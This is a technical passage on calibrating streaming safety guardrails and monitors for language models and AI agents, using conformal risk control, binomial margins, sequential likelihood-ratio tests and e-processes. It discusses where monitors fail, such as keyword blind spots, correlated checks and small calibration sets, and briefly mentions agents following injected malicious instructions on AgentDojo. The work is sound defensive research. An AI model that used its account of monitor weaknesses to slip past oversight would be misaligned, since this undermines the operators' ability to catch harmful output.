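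Guardrails that score each token without rereading the earlier ones have the same overlap, though less visibly. Kavumba and colleagues compute StreamGuard's score from the model's hidden state at the current token, an internal summary that depends on all the tokens before it. Every check also shares the same prompt. This matters most for a guardrail that judges mainly by the prompt, as Lenin and colleagues suspected their base model did.

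Blind spots in the classifier are another source of correlation between checks. If a guardrail has learned to treat a certain word as dangerous, it can make the same mistake at every later check, because the word remains in the text. *NExT-Guard* provides some evidence of this kind of error. It compares the points at which guardrails intervened with human annotations of the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two guardrails trained on token labels, a Qwen3Guard streaming model and the largest Streaming Content Monitor, tended to intervene before any unsafe content had appeared, which the paper attributes to keywords.

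That is only indirect evidence about false alarms. The 300 responses all contained unsafe passages, and the comparison covers only the first intervention on each, so it doesn't show whether the guardrails would keep flagging a safe response that used the same words. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing guardrail. Still, keyword errors would flag some safe responses repeatedly and most not at all, which is closer to the crime-novel example than to the mixture.

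The same overlap limits how much evidence a run of high scores provides. Ten high scores caused by one word are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a rule that multiplied them as if they were independent would greatly overstate the evidence for halting.

### What correlation does to a debounce

A debounce halts the output only after consecutive flags, so its benefit depends on how false flags are distributed across checks. The table compares a monitor that halts at the first flag with one that needs two consecutive flags. Every row uses ten checks, each with a 5% false positive rate.

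| How the false flags fall | Halt at the first flag | Halt after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks always agree | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Only 9.5% of safe responses ever set off flags | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Half of responses get one shared verdict, half get independent checks | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| All checks independent | 40.1% | 2.1% |
| No safe response gets more than one flag | 50.0% | 0% |

The debounce cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of about 19 when checks are independent, but it removes only about one false alarm in nine for responses that repeatedly set the guardrail off. It therefore helps least with errors caused by a shared prompt or a dangerous-looking keyword.

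A rule that needs $m$ consecutive flags has a false alarm rate between 0 and $np/m$, because responses average $np$ false flags and each wrongly halted response has at least $m$. For two flags in a row and ten checks, the upper limit is 25%. The guardrail would reach this limit if its false flags always came in consecutive pairs and no response got more than one pair.

A debounce may not give the operator an earlier warning, even when it suppresses false alarms. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* reports a test of monitors that needed 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens to raise an alarm, each with its threshold reset to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Requiring longer runs allowed a lower threshold, so the monitors flagged more tokens before the failure. The first alarm came no earlier, however, because many of those flags occurred before the required run was complete.

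### What counts as one observation?

Suppose an operator calibrates on 20 safe responses of 160 tokens each, scoring every token, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the 3,200 scores exceed it. The per-check false alarm rate on the calibration data is then about 5%, but with 160 checks per response, the bounds above allow a per-response rate anywhere from 5% to 100%.

The 3,200 scores don't even pin down the per-check rate very precisely. If the operator estimates it from $N$ responses with $m$ checks each, and two checks on the same response have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

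$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term outside the brackets is the variance for independent checks. At $\rho=0.5$, the bracketed term equals 80.5, so the 3,200 scores are worth about 40 independent ones. Increasing that number much would require more responses rather than longer ones, because it cannot exceed $N/\rho$, which is 40 here.

Each response counts as only one observation of the false alarm rate, so twenty safe responses with no false alarms are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 14%. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence in a false alarm rate of at most 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases before any finite threshold qualifies. The minimum is 59 because, if the true rate were 5%, the probability that all 59 cases would pass is $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$, while for 58 cases it is slightly more than 5%.

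One of Gao's experiments fell short of this minimum. The monitor read an AI agent's internal activations before each web browser action, on tasks from the ST-WebAgentBench benchmark. The test data had 2,237 actions from 173 runs, but many runs were versions of the same task, and the calibration data contained only 23 independent safe task templates. Even a 10% target needs 29. The monitor therefore had no finite threshold and raised no alarms, which Gao rightly reports as an abstention instead of a false alarm rate of zero.

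Requests can also repeat across datasets. In another of the four benchmarks, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, 52 of them in the part set aside for calibration. Results on those requests are weak evidence of how the monitor performs on new ones, so Gao also reported results on the 762 requests that did not appear in the training data.

False alarms can also be counted per task instead of per response. Agents often retry a task when an attempt fails, and a false alarm on any attempt can interrupt the user's task or require a person to review it. If each safe attempt has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten safe attempts is between 5% (if the false alarms always occur together) and 50% (if no two ever do). A threshold calibrated on single attempts therefore doesn't guarantee a 5% rate per task.

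When an agent attempts a task several times, Gao uses the highest score among the safe attempts to measure the false alarm rate and the highest among the unsafe attempts to measure detection. One task can count toward both, because the agent may follow a malicious instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Gao treated ten attempts as one unit on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, and the results varied sharply with the number of attempts counted. Gao scored all ten attempts even after an alarm, so the ten-attempt rate doesn't describe an agent that runs once or a system that cancels the remaining retries after the first alarm. The operator therefore has to decide how retries work before calibrating.

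Chat has a similar problem when users rephrase a request after a halt. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction, because each prompt may depend on earlier responses, which makes exchangeability hard to justify. Xie proposes this approach without an experiment to support it, but the statistical point is sound. Conversations with different users may be exchangeable even when the responses within each conversation are not. Treating each conversation as one observation makes the calibration set smaller, so 1,000 responses from 50 conversations provide only 50 observations.

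### A calibrated probability doesn't limit false alarms

Another approach is to convert the guardrail's score into an accurate probability that the response is safe, and halt when it drops below, say, 1%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on AI agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems. After each step, a verifier, which serves as the guardrail, estimated how likely the agent was to reach a correct answer. The monitor stopped the run if the estimate fell below the target false alarm rate.

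With the verifier's raw estimates and a target false alarm rate of 40%, the monitor stopped 60% of the successful runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Recalibrating the estimates against labelled runs did not reliably keep the rate below the target either. Repeated checking contributes to these failures, because an estimate can be calibrated at each step and still fall below the threshold at some point in many successful runs. But the rule can also fail with a single check, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with a toy example.

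In the example, the score is the probability that an output is good, and it takes only two values. Of 100,000 outputs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated, so 495 of the first group are good and 500 of the second. A monitor that halts everything scoring 0.01 or less halts the whole first group. It therefore halts 495 of the 995 good outputs:

$$P(\text{halt}\mid\text{good}) = \frac{0.005 \times 0.99}{0.00995} \approx 50\%.$$

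Calibration guarantees only that at most 1% of the halted outputs are good. The false alarm rate also depends on how common good outputs are. In the example, only about 1% of all outputs are good, so half of the good outputs are halted even though they make up a small fraction of the halted group. If 99% of outputs were good, a single check with a perfectly calibrated score and the same cut would halt at most about 0.01% of the good ones.

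## Can a threshold calibrated on whole responses bound the errors?

A threshold limits the false alarm rate if the operator sets it by counting how many complete safe responses it would have halted. The operator needs labelled responses and must keep the stopping rule fixed afterwards, but does not need accurate probabilities from the guardrail or a model of how the checks depend on each other.

### One number per response

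The plain threshold halts a response exactly when its highest score, $M$, crosses $\lambda$, so the operator can replay a safe response to the guardrail and keep only $M$. A response that scores 0.05, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.10 has $M = 0.62$, so the threshold halts it exactly when $\lambda$ is below 0.62. This is true even if the same word caused both 0.62 and 0.58. After replaying 199 safe responses, the operator has 199 values of $M$ and only has to work out where the 200th is likely to fall.

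Other stopping rules also reduce each response to one number, if lowering the threshold never delays a halt. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes the general version, which records the setting at which the error disappears for each calibration example. For the scores 0.72, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.71, that setting is 0.75 for a plain threshold, 0.72 for a rule that needs two flags in total, and 0.71 for a rule that needs two in a row. An operator can therefore calibrate a rule that requires repeated flags (a debounce) in the same way as a plain threshold.

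To keep the bound valid when scores tie, Gao stops a response only if its score is above the threshold, and the calculations below do the same. Suppose 30 of the 199 responses share the top score of 0.95 and the operator sets the threshold there. This rule would stop none of them, while a rule that also stopped responses scoring exactly 0.95 would stop all 30.

Tied scores can still reduce detection because the threshold has to jump from one score to the next. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which calibrates language models as email classifiers, reports an unacceptable loss of detections with single runs of GPT-4o. Averaging three runs brought detection back to 73% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, probably because averaging produces more distinct scores.

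### A bound on average

*Conformal risk control* is a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, for limiting an average error. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to monitors like these. Let $n$ be the number of safe calibration responses and $\hat F(\lambda)$ the share of them whose highest score exceeds $\lambda$. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the operator sorts the highest scores and takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

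$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat F(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 safe responses and a 5% target, a threshold can halt $j$ of them if $(j+1)/200 \le 0.05$. That allows at most nine false alarms on the calibration set, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The proof extends the ranking argument from the example with 19 calibration responses. If the operator knew the new response's score and chose the lowest threshold exceeded by at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ scores, the new score would exceed that threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. The operator doesn't know the new score, so the calibration includes the term $1/(n+1)$, which counts the new response as a false alarm. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the hypothetical one, so it can't halt more safe responses.

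The correction matters most for small samples. With 20 safe responses, an operator who accepted an observed rate of 5% would allow one false alarm, and the true rate would average $2/21$, or 9.5%. Conformal risk control would allow no false alarms, and the true rate would average 4.8%.

Here $n$ counts only safe responses. If a calibration set of 1,000 responses contained just ten safe ones, using $n = 1{,}000$ in the formula would allow the highest of the ten safe scores as the threshold. The true false alarm rate would then average $1/11$, or 9.1%.

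The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this bound holds only on average over calibration sets, but an operator usually draws one set and applies its threshold to all later traffic. With 199 responses and no ties, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 46% of calibration sets, and it exceeds about 7.8% for one set in 20. An operator with one of those worst sets and 10,000 safe responses a day would halt about 780 or more of them daily, instead of 500, until the next calibration.

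### A bound for nearly every calibration set

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this problem for ordinary classifiers in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold with an observed false positive rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

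Their solution is to leave a margin, which they calculate from the binomial distribution. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the same calculation to the highest score in a run. The operator picks a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and sets the threshold at the $r$-th highest calibration score, where $r$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

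For 199 safe responses, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the sum is 2.7% when $r = 5$ and 6.4% when $r = 6$. The operator therefore uses the fifth-highest score, which allows four false alarms on the calibration set.

The proof is short if no scores tie. Let $q$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all safe responses exceed. The false alarm rate over all safe responses is above $\alpha$ only if the threshold is below $q$, and then at most $r-1$ calibration scores exceed $q$. Each calibration score exceeds $q$ with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, so the number that do is binomial. The sum above is the probability that this number is at most $r-1$, and the operator chose $r$ to keep that probability at or below $\delta$.

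The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table uses a 5% target throughout, with 95% confidence for the high-probability threshold. The true rates are averages over calibration sets, assuming no ties.

| Safe responses | False alarms allowed, conformal risk control | Average true rate | False alarms allowed, high-probability threshold | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 5.0% | 0 | 1.7% |
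| 100 | 4 | 5.0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 199 | 9 | 5.0% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 372 | 17 | 4.8% | 11 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 5.0% | 38 | 3.9% |

An operator can waste some of this allowance by splitting it between $\alpha$ and $\delta$. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the average false alarm rate of a high-probability threshold is at most $\alpha + \delta$, so they set $\alpha$ to 4.5% and $\delta$ to 0.5% to keep the sum at 5%. With 199 safe responses, those settings would allow only one false alarm, and the true rate would average 1%. An operator who only wants an average of at most 5% doesn't need the split, since the table shows that the ordinary high-probability threshold already averages 2.5%.

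Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a more general formula that also covers errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It is looser for yes-or-no errors, so it would allow three false alarms in the 199-response example instead of four.

The smallest usable calibration set is one in which the threshold can sit at the highest score, $r = 1$. The sum then has a single term, $(1-\alpha)^n$, and solving for $n$ gives

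$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Gao calculates that a 5% target at 95% confidence requires at least 59 safe responses. The minimum rises to 299 for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. Raising the confidence to 99% adds relatively few responses, bringing the minimum for a 5% target to 90. Even with the minimum number of responses, one odd safe response with a very high score can raise the threshold so much that the guardrail becomes nearly useless. Conformal risk control needs only 19, 99 and 999 responses for the 5%, 1% and 0.1% targets.

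### Why exchangeable responses aren't enough

Schirmer and colleagues assume only exchangeable calibration data for both methods. Exchangeability is enough for conformal risk control, but Gao points out that the binomial calculation needs independent responses.

Suppose an operator draws one prompt template at random and generates 59 safe responses from it, and the template alone determines each response's highest score. All 59 responses, and the next one from that template, then have the same highest score. They are exchangeable, so the average bound holds for the next response. But if traffic draws a new template each time, the 59 responses provide only one independent score. A threshold set at that score has a 95% chance of a true false alarm rate above 5%, whereas the high-probability guarantee would allow at most a 5% chance.

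Keeping one response per template or per user would bring the data closer to independence.

### Bounding missed detections

For missed detections, the operator calibrates on unsafe responses and counts those whose highest score does not exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold never increases this count, so the operator uses the highest threshold that meets the target. With 199 unsafe responses and a 5% target, conformal risk control again allows nine errors, which puts the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. The high-probability version allows four, which puts it just below the fifth-lowest. Either threshold may be too low to meet a target for false alarms.

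Unsafe responses are usually harder to collect. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, the operator would have to label about 5,900 randomly chosen responses to find 59 unsafe ones. Red-teaming produces them faster, but a bound calibrated on red-team responses applies only to responses of that kind.

Tong and colleagues had the same shortage when they applied their method to predicting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a killing, and their method uses half of such cases to train the classifier. That left 30, but certifying a 5% miss rate requires 45 even at 90% confidence. For their best classifier, they suggested limiting the miss rate to 20%.

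Sadhuka and colleagues remark that a user could control missed detections by swapping the two hypotheses in their test. Taken literally, this would make "this response is unsafe" the null hypothesis, and rejecting it would mean clearing the response as safe. The test would limit how often the monitor clears unsafe responses, but a response would count as unsafe only if it reached the end without being cleared, which is too late to halt it. Calibrating the ordinary alarm threshold on unsafe responses avoids this problem.

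### Bounding late alarms

A bound on missed detections doesn't limit how much harmful text the model writes before the halt. Suppose an alarm counts as on time only if it comes no later than $k$ tokens after the harm onset $h$. Lowering the threshold can't make an alarm later, so the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues also covers failures to raise an alarm on time, although they don't test this case. For each unsafe calibration response, the operator keeps the highest score among the checks up to token $h+k$, then calibrates the threshold on these scores as for missed detections.

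Guardrail B from the opening example gave an unsafe five-sentence response the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. Suppose each sentence has ten tokens, the guardrail checks the response after each sentence, and the harm begins at token 21.

| Tokens allowed after onset | Last check that counts | Highest score by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | after token 20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | after token 30 | 0.60 |
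| 20 | after token 40 | 0.70 |
| No limit | after token 50 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.80 flags this response, but only after all three deadlines have passed. When only five tokens are allowed, every check before the deadline also comes before the harm, so the guardrail would have to predict it. No threshold can meet a deadline that passes before the first check, and if this happens in more than a share $\alpha$ of unsafe responses, no threshold can meet the target.

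The operator needs to know where the harm begins in every unsafe calibration response, and a label for the whole response doesn't provide this. An error in marking this point also moves the deadline for the alarm. If an annotator marks the onset ten tokens late, an alarm 25 tokens after the true onset will appear to meet a 20-token limit.

Instead of setting a deadline, an operator could limit the average share of the harmful text that the model writes before the halt. In the example, sentences 3 to 5 contain 30 harmful tokens. A threshold of 0.65 halts after 20 of them, for an error of 0.67, and a threshold of 0.50 halts after ten, for an error of 0.33. Conformal risk control can bound the average of this error.

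Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a similar error on medical images, the share of an intestinal polyp's pixels that a model misses. With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration images, the average error over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits were therefore above 10%, as expected when a guarantee covers only the average.

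The method fails if the operator also counts alarms before the onset as errors. Lowering the threshold can then make a late alarm timely or a timely alarm premature, so the error can fall or rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the error can move in both directions, their procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one of their remedies, which replaces the error at each threshold with the worst error at that threshold or any more cautious one.

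That remedy fails here because the most cautious monitor halts at the first check. If the harm starts later, that halt is premature, so the replacement error is 1 at every threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker property can be enough, namely that adding one more response barely changes the chosen threshold's error. It is simpler to calibrate late and premature alarms separately, since each error moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

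### An overall bound can hide large differences

All of these bounds are *marginal*, meaning they limit the error rate averaged over the whole mix of responses. A *conditional* bound would hold within each topic, for each prompt or at each response length. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor based on visible text had an overall false alarm rate of 2.7% at a threshold set for 5%, but a rate of 14.3% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Both figures come from the same two false alarms, which occurred among only 14 safe Slack cases, so the true Slack rate is very uncertain. But the overall bound would allow such a difference even with much more data.

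False alarm rates almost inevitably differ by response length, because longer responses get more checks. Suppose half of safe responses get five checks and half get 80, and each check has the same independent chance of a false alarm. A threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 5% would then halt about 0.6% of the short responses and 9.4% of the long ones.

The usual solution is to calibrate each group separately. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking claims by AI agents that manage energy systems, does this for six types of claim and obtains a false alarm bound for each. A guardrail could do the same with topics if it can identify the topic from the prompt. It can't choose a threshold by final length, because the final length isn't known until the model finishes writing.

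Separate calibration also takes more data. With 20 topics, a 5% target and 95% confidence for each topic, the operator needs at least 59 safe responses per topic, or 1,180 in total. For 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold at once, the operator can divide the 5% failure probability by 20, which raises the minimum to 117 per topic, or 2,340 in total. This method cannot provide a bound for every possible prompt, because it would need calibration responses to each one.

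### Changing the rule after calibration

The calibrated threshold is valid only for the stopping rule used in calibration, which includes the guardrail's weights, instructions and schedule of checks. If the operator switches from checking every sentence to checking every token, each response's highest score will probably rise, and the old threshold will halt more safe responses than the bound allows. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the whole classifier before calibration, calibrating on fresh examples, and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

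Dropping some checks, or adding a debounce at the same threshold, cannot increase the number of halts. The false alarm bound therefore still holds, but a bound on missed detections is no longer guaranteed.

The operator also has to design the rule without looking at the calibration responses. *ReCIRC* (2026) states this as an assumption of conformal risk control, which treats the set of possible decision rules as fixed in advance. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that the guarantee holds for scores that combine several signals if the operator learned the combination from separate data.

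Choosing among several rules raises the same problem. If an operator calibrates ten rules on the same responses, each with 95% confidence, the probability that at least one exceeds its target can be as high as 50%, and the rule that looks best may be one that does. The operator can choose a rule using other data and calibrate only that one, or calibrate all ten at 99.5% confidence, which takes at least 104 safe responses instead of 59.

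### Thresholds that change with position

Schirmer and colleagues describe their monitor's single threshold as a limitation, because scores may depend systematically on where in the response the check occurs. They suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. Choosing dozens of thresholds on the calibration set would again raise the problem of choosing between rules, but there is a simpler way to let the threshold vary.

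The operator uses separate data to choose an offset $b_k$ for each check $k$, such as the typical score of a safe response at that check. The monitor halts when $s_k - b_k$ exceeds a single number $c$, so the threshold at check $k$ is $c + b_k$. The operator calibrates $c$ on the highest adjusted score in each response. The proof by Sadhuka and colleagues covers this procedure because it allows any scoring function at each step, as long as the operator fixes the functions beforehand.

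In the following example, the guardrail starts out suspicious of the prompt and becomes more reliable as it reads the response.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe response | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Offset | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Safe response, adjusted | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
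| Unsafe response, adjusted | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Any single threshold on the raw scores that halts the unsafe response also halts the safe one. On the adjusted scores, any $c$ from 0.35 up to just below 0.65 halts only the unsafe response.

Poorly chosen offsets can reduce detection but don't invalidate the false alarm bound. This risk is greatest late in long responses, where there are few examples for estimating an offset. High offsets early in a response also make the guardrail slower to react to responses that are harmful from the first sentence.

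The scoring function at each step can use all the scores so far instead of only the latest one. A moderately high score that persists for ten checks could then count for more than a single spike, and the operator would still calibrate the threshold on the highest value the function reaches in each safe response.

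## Can accumulated evidence be checked at every token?

A threshold on the highest score does not account for how many times the guardrail has flagged a response. The *likelihood ratio* uses every score so far. It measures how much more probable those scores are if the response is unsafe than if it is safe. If the operator knows exactly how safe responses score, the threshold can be set without a calibration set, and halting when the ratio reaches 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however many checks the response gets.

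### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose each guardrail check returns either a flag or a pass, flags 80% of unsafe prefixes and 5% of safe ones, and errs independently of the other checks on the same response. A flag is then $0.80/0.05 = 16$ times as probable on an unsafe response as on a safe one, and a pass is $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$ times as probable. The evidence starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 16 and each pass by 0.21.

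| Check | Result | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | flag | 16 | 3.4 |
| 3 | flag | 16 | 53.9 |

A monitor with a threshold of 20 halts this response at check 3. Unlike a debounce, the monitor counts passes in the response's favour. After two passes, two flags bring the evidence to only 11.3, so the monitor waits for a third flag.

### Wald's two boundaries

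The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. In a guardrail, the test halts the response when the evidence reaches an upper boundary $A$, clears it when the evidence falls to a lower boundary $B$, and otherwise checks again.

The boundaries follow from the two error rates the operator will accept, $\alpha$ for false alarms and $\beta$ for missed detections. Every sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary is at least $A$ times as probable on an unsafe response as on a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences gives $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The same argument at the lower boundary gives $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Wald treated both as equalities and solved them:

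$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With targets of 5% false alarms and 10% misses, $A$ is 18 and $B$ is about 0.105. In the example, two flags at the start halt the response and two passes clear it. If responses are long enough for every test to finish, the test halts about 0.8% of safe responses and clears about 4.3% of unsafe ones. Both rates are well below their targets because the evidence tends to overshoot the boundaries by a wide margin. Two flags raise it to 256, although 18 is enough to halt the response. The test takes an average of 2.3 checks for a safe response and 2.5 for an unsafe one.

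A guardrail that stopped checking after two passes would miss any harm that began in the third sentence. To avoid this, an operator can drop the lower boundary and check until the response ends. The false alarm bound stays the same, because $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$ implies $\alpha \le 1/A$ wherever the lower boundary is. With a threshold of 20 and no lower boundary, the monitor in the example halts about 0.9% of safe responses.

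A stricter false alarm target adds little delay. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the evidence on an unsafe response takes an average of roughly $\log b/\mu$ checks to reach a threshold $b$. Here $\mu$ is the average logarithm of the factor by which each check on an unsafe response multiplies the evidence. In the example $\mu$ is 1.91, so a target ten times stricter adds about 1.2 checks. The formula is only a rough guide when the threshold is low. For a threshold of 20 it gives 1.6 checks, but the monitor needs at least two flags and takes about 2.65 checks on average.

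### Why safe responses rarely reach the threshold

The false alarm bound doesn't depend on the checks being independent. Let $p$ be the probability of a score sequence on a safe response and $q$ its probability on an unsafe one. The evidence after $k$ checks is

$$L_k = \frac{q(s_1,\dots,s_k)}{p(s_1,\dots,s_k)} = L_{k-1}\cdot\frac{q(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}{p(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}.$$

On a safe response, the next score follows $p$. The average value of the new factor, given all the earlier scores, is therefore

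$$\sum_{s} p(s \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})\,\frac{q(s \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})}{p(s \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})} = \sum_{s} q(s \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}) = 1.$$

The sum can be less than 1 if an unsafe response can produce a score that a safe one never does. When the sum is 1, the expected value of the evidence after the next check on a safe response equals its current value. Statisticians call a process with this property a *martingale*. In the example, a check on a safe response multiplies the evidence by 16 with probability 5% and by 0.21 with probability 95%, so the average factor is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$.

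The likelihood ratio is one kind of *e-process*. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) defines an e-process as a nonnegative running measure of evidence that starts at 1 or less and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, for any stopping rule that uses only the information available so far. The likelihood ratio also meets the narrower definition that Polson and colleagues use.

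The bound on false alarms is *Ville's inequality*. For any e-process $E_k$, if the response is safe,

$$P\left(E_k \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at some check } k\right) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the monitor stops when the evidence reaches 20, or at the end of the response if it never does. If more than 5% of safe responses reached 20, their average evidence at the stop would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. An e-process can't average more than 1 on safe responses, so at most 5% of them reach 20. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning it holds for five checks, 160 checks, or a number that nobody fixed in advance.

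Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939, before Wald's test (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*). The evidence can also be read as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the response is unsafe. If the response is safe, the gambler has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20 units.

Only $p$ has to be correct for this bound, because the proof works for any probability distribution $q$. A poor choice of $q$ leads to missed detections. If long and short safe responses score differently, $p$ at check $k$ has to describe the safe responses still running at that check, since the others never produce a $k$-th score. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same likelihood ratio for AI agents, computed from all of a run's scores so far, but they have to learn it from labelled runs, and with a learned ratio the $1/\alpha$ threshold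 no longer guarantees the bound.

Tests that allow checking at any time can also detect less. In a simulated clinical trial with 20 planned analyses, Sokolova and Sokolov found that an e-process detected a real treatment effect in 72.3% of trials, while a conventional test designed for those 20 analyses detected it in 86.1%. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had the advantage. A guardrail with a known schedule and plenty of calibration data is more like the trial with planned analyses, so a calibrated threshold may catch more unsafe responses than the $1/\alpha$ threshold does.

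### When the checks agree

The martingale proof allows any correlation between checks, but the operator has to model that correlation in $p$. Suppose three checks always agree, perhaps because they react to the same word in the prompt, and each flags 80% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. Three flags are no more informative than one, so the correct likelihood ratio is $0.80/0.05 = 16$. An operator who multiplied the factors as if the checks were independent would get $16^3 = 4{,}096$.

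With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 100, and the miscalculated evidence passes it at the second flag. This happens on 5% of safe responses, so the actual false alarm rate is 5%. A stricter target doesn't fix this. If ten checks always agree, the miscalculated evidence reaches about 1.1 trillion on the same 5% of safe responses, which passes the threshold even for a target of one in a trillion.

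Correlation is usually less extreme. Suppose a check flags a safe response with probability 50% if the previous check flagged it and 2.6% if the previous check passed it. For an unsafe response, these probabilities are 90% and 40%. Overall, each check still flags 5% of safe responses and 80% of unsafe ones. The table gives the correct evidence under each pattern.

| Results so far | Independent checks | Flags tend to repeat | Checks always agree |
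|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Flag, flag | 256 | 28.8 | 16 |
| Flag, flag, flag | 4,096 | 51.8 | 16 |
| Pass, flag, flag | 53.9 | 5.8 | impossible |

If flags tend to repeat and the operator uses the figures for independent checks, a nominal 1% test wrongly halts 2.5% of safe responses by the second check. Even when the evidence is calculated correctly, the threshold can be too cautious. If the checks always agree, the evidence never exceeds 16, so a 5% test with a threshold of 20 never halts a response. A rule that halted at the first flag would have a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, but Ville's inequality for a threshold of 16 guarantees only that the rate is at most 6.25%.

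To use the likelihood ratio in the middle column, the operator must know how the probability of a flag depends on everything that came before. Sixteen checks that return only a flag or a pass have 65,536 possible sequences of results. The likelihood ratio can handle any correlation in theory, but it is hard to use in practice because the operator must specify so much detail.

### Betting on the next flag

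A betting test needs less information than the full likelihood ratio. The operator supplies only an upper limit $b$ on the probability that the next check will falsely flag a safe response. Let $X_k$ be 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Before check $k$, the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda_k$ between 0 and $1/b$, and after the check it multiplies the evidence by

$$1 + \lambda_k\,(X_k - b).$$

If the true probability of a false flag, given everything so far, is $\pi_k$, the average factor is $1+\lambda_k(\pi_k - b)$. This is at most 1 when $\pi_k \le b$, so the evidence is an e-process if $\pi_k \le b$ always holds. With $b = 0.05$ and a stake of $\lambda_k \approx 15.8$, a flag multiplies the evidence by 16 and a pass multiplies it by 0.21, so the earlier example is a betting test with a fixed stake.

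However, the limit has to hold after every possible history. An average of 5% over all checks isn't enough. When flags tend to repeat, a safe response that has just received a flag has a 50% chance of another. The next check then multiplies the evidence by

$$0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 0.21 \approx 8.1$$

on average, when the average should be at most 1. A smaller stake reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With a stake of 1, the average factor is still 1.45.

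The operator could restore the bound by setting $b$ to 50%, the highest probability of a flag after any history. The best fixed stake for an 80% detection rate would multiply the evidence by 1.6 for a flag and 0.4 for a pass. The monitor would then need seven flags in a row to reach 20, instead of two. It could do better with a limit of 2.6% after a pass and 50% after a flag, but the operator would again have to know how the flags depend on one another.

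A false flag can make another more likely even if the checks don't affect each other. In the earlier crime-novel example, each check flagged 5% of safe responses, but every flag fell within the same 9.5% of them. After one flag, the response is known to be in that group, so the probability of another false flag rises from 5% to 52.5%. If the monitor keeps betting against a 5% limit, its evidence tends to grow on these responses, and given enough checks it will halt nearly all of them. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 only delays those false alarms, so a nominal 0.1% test would also approach a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

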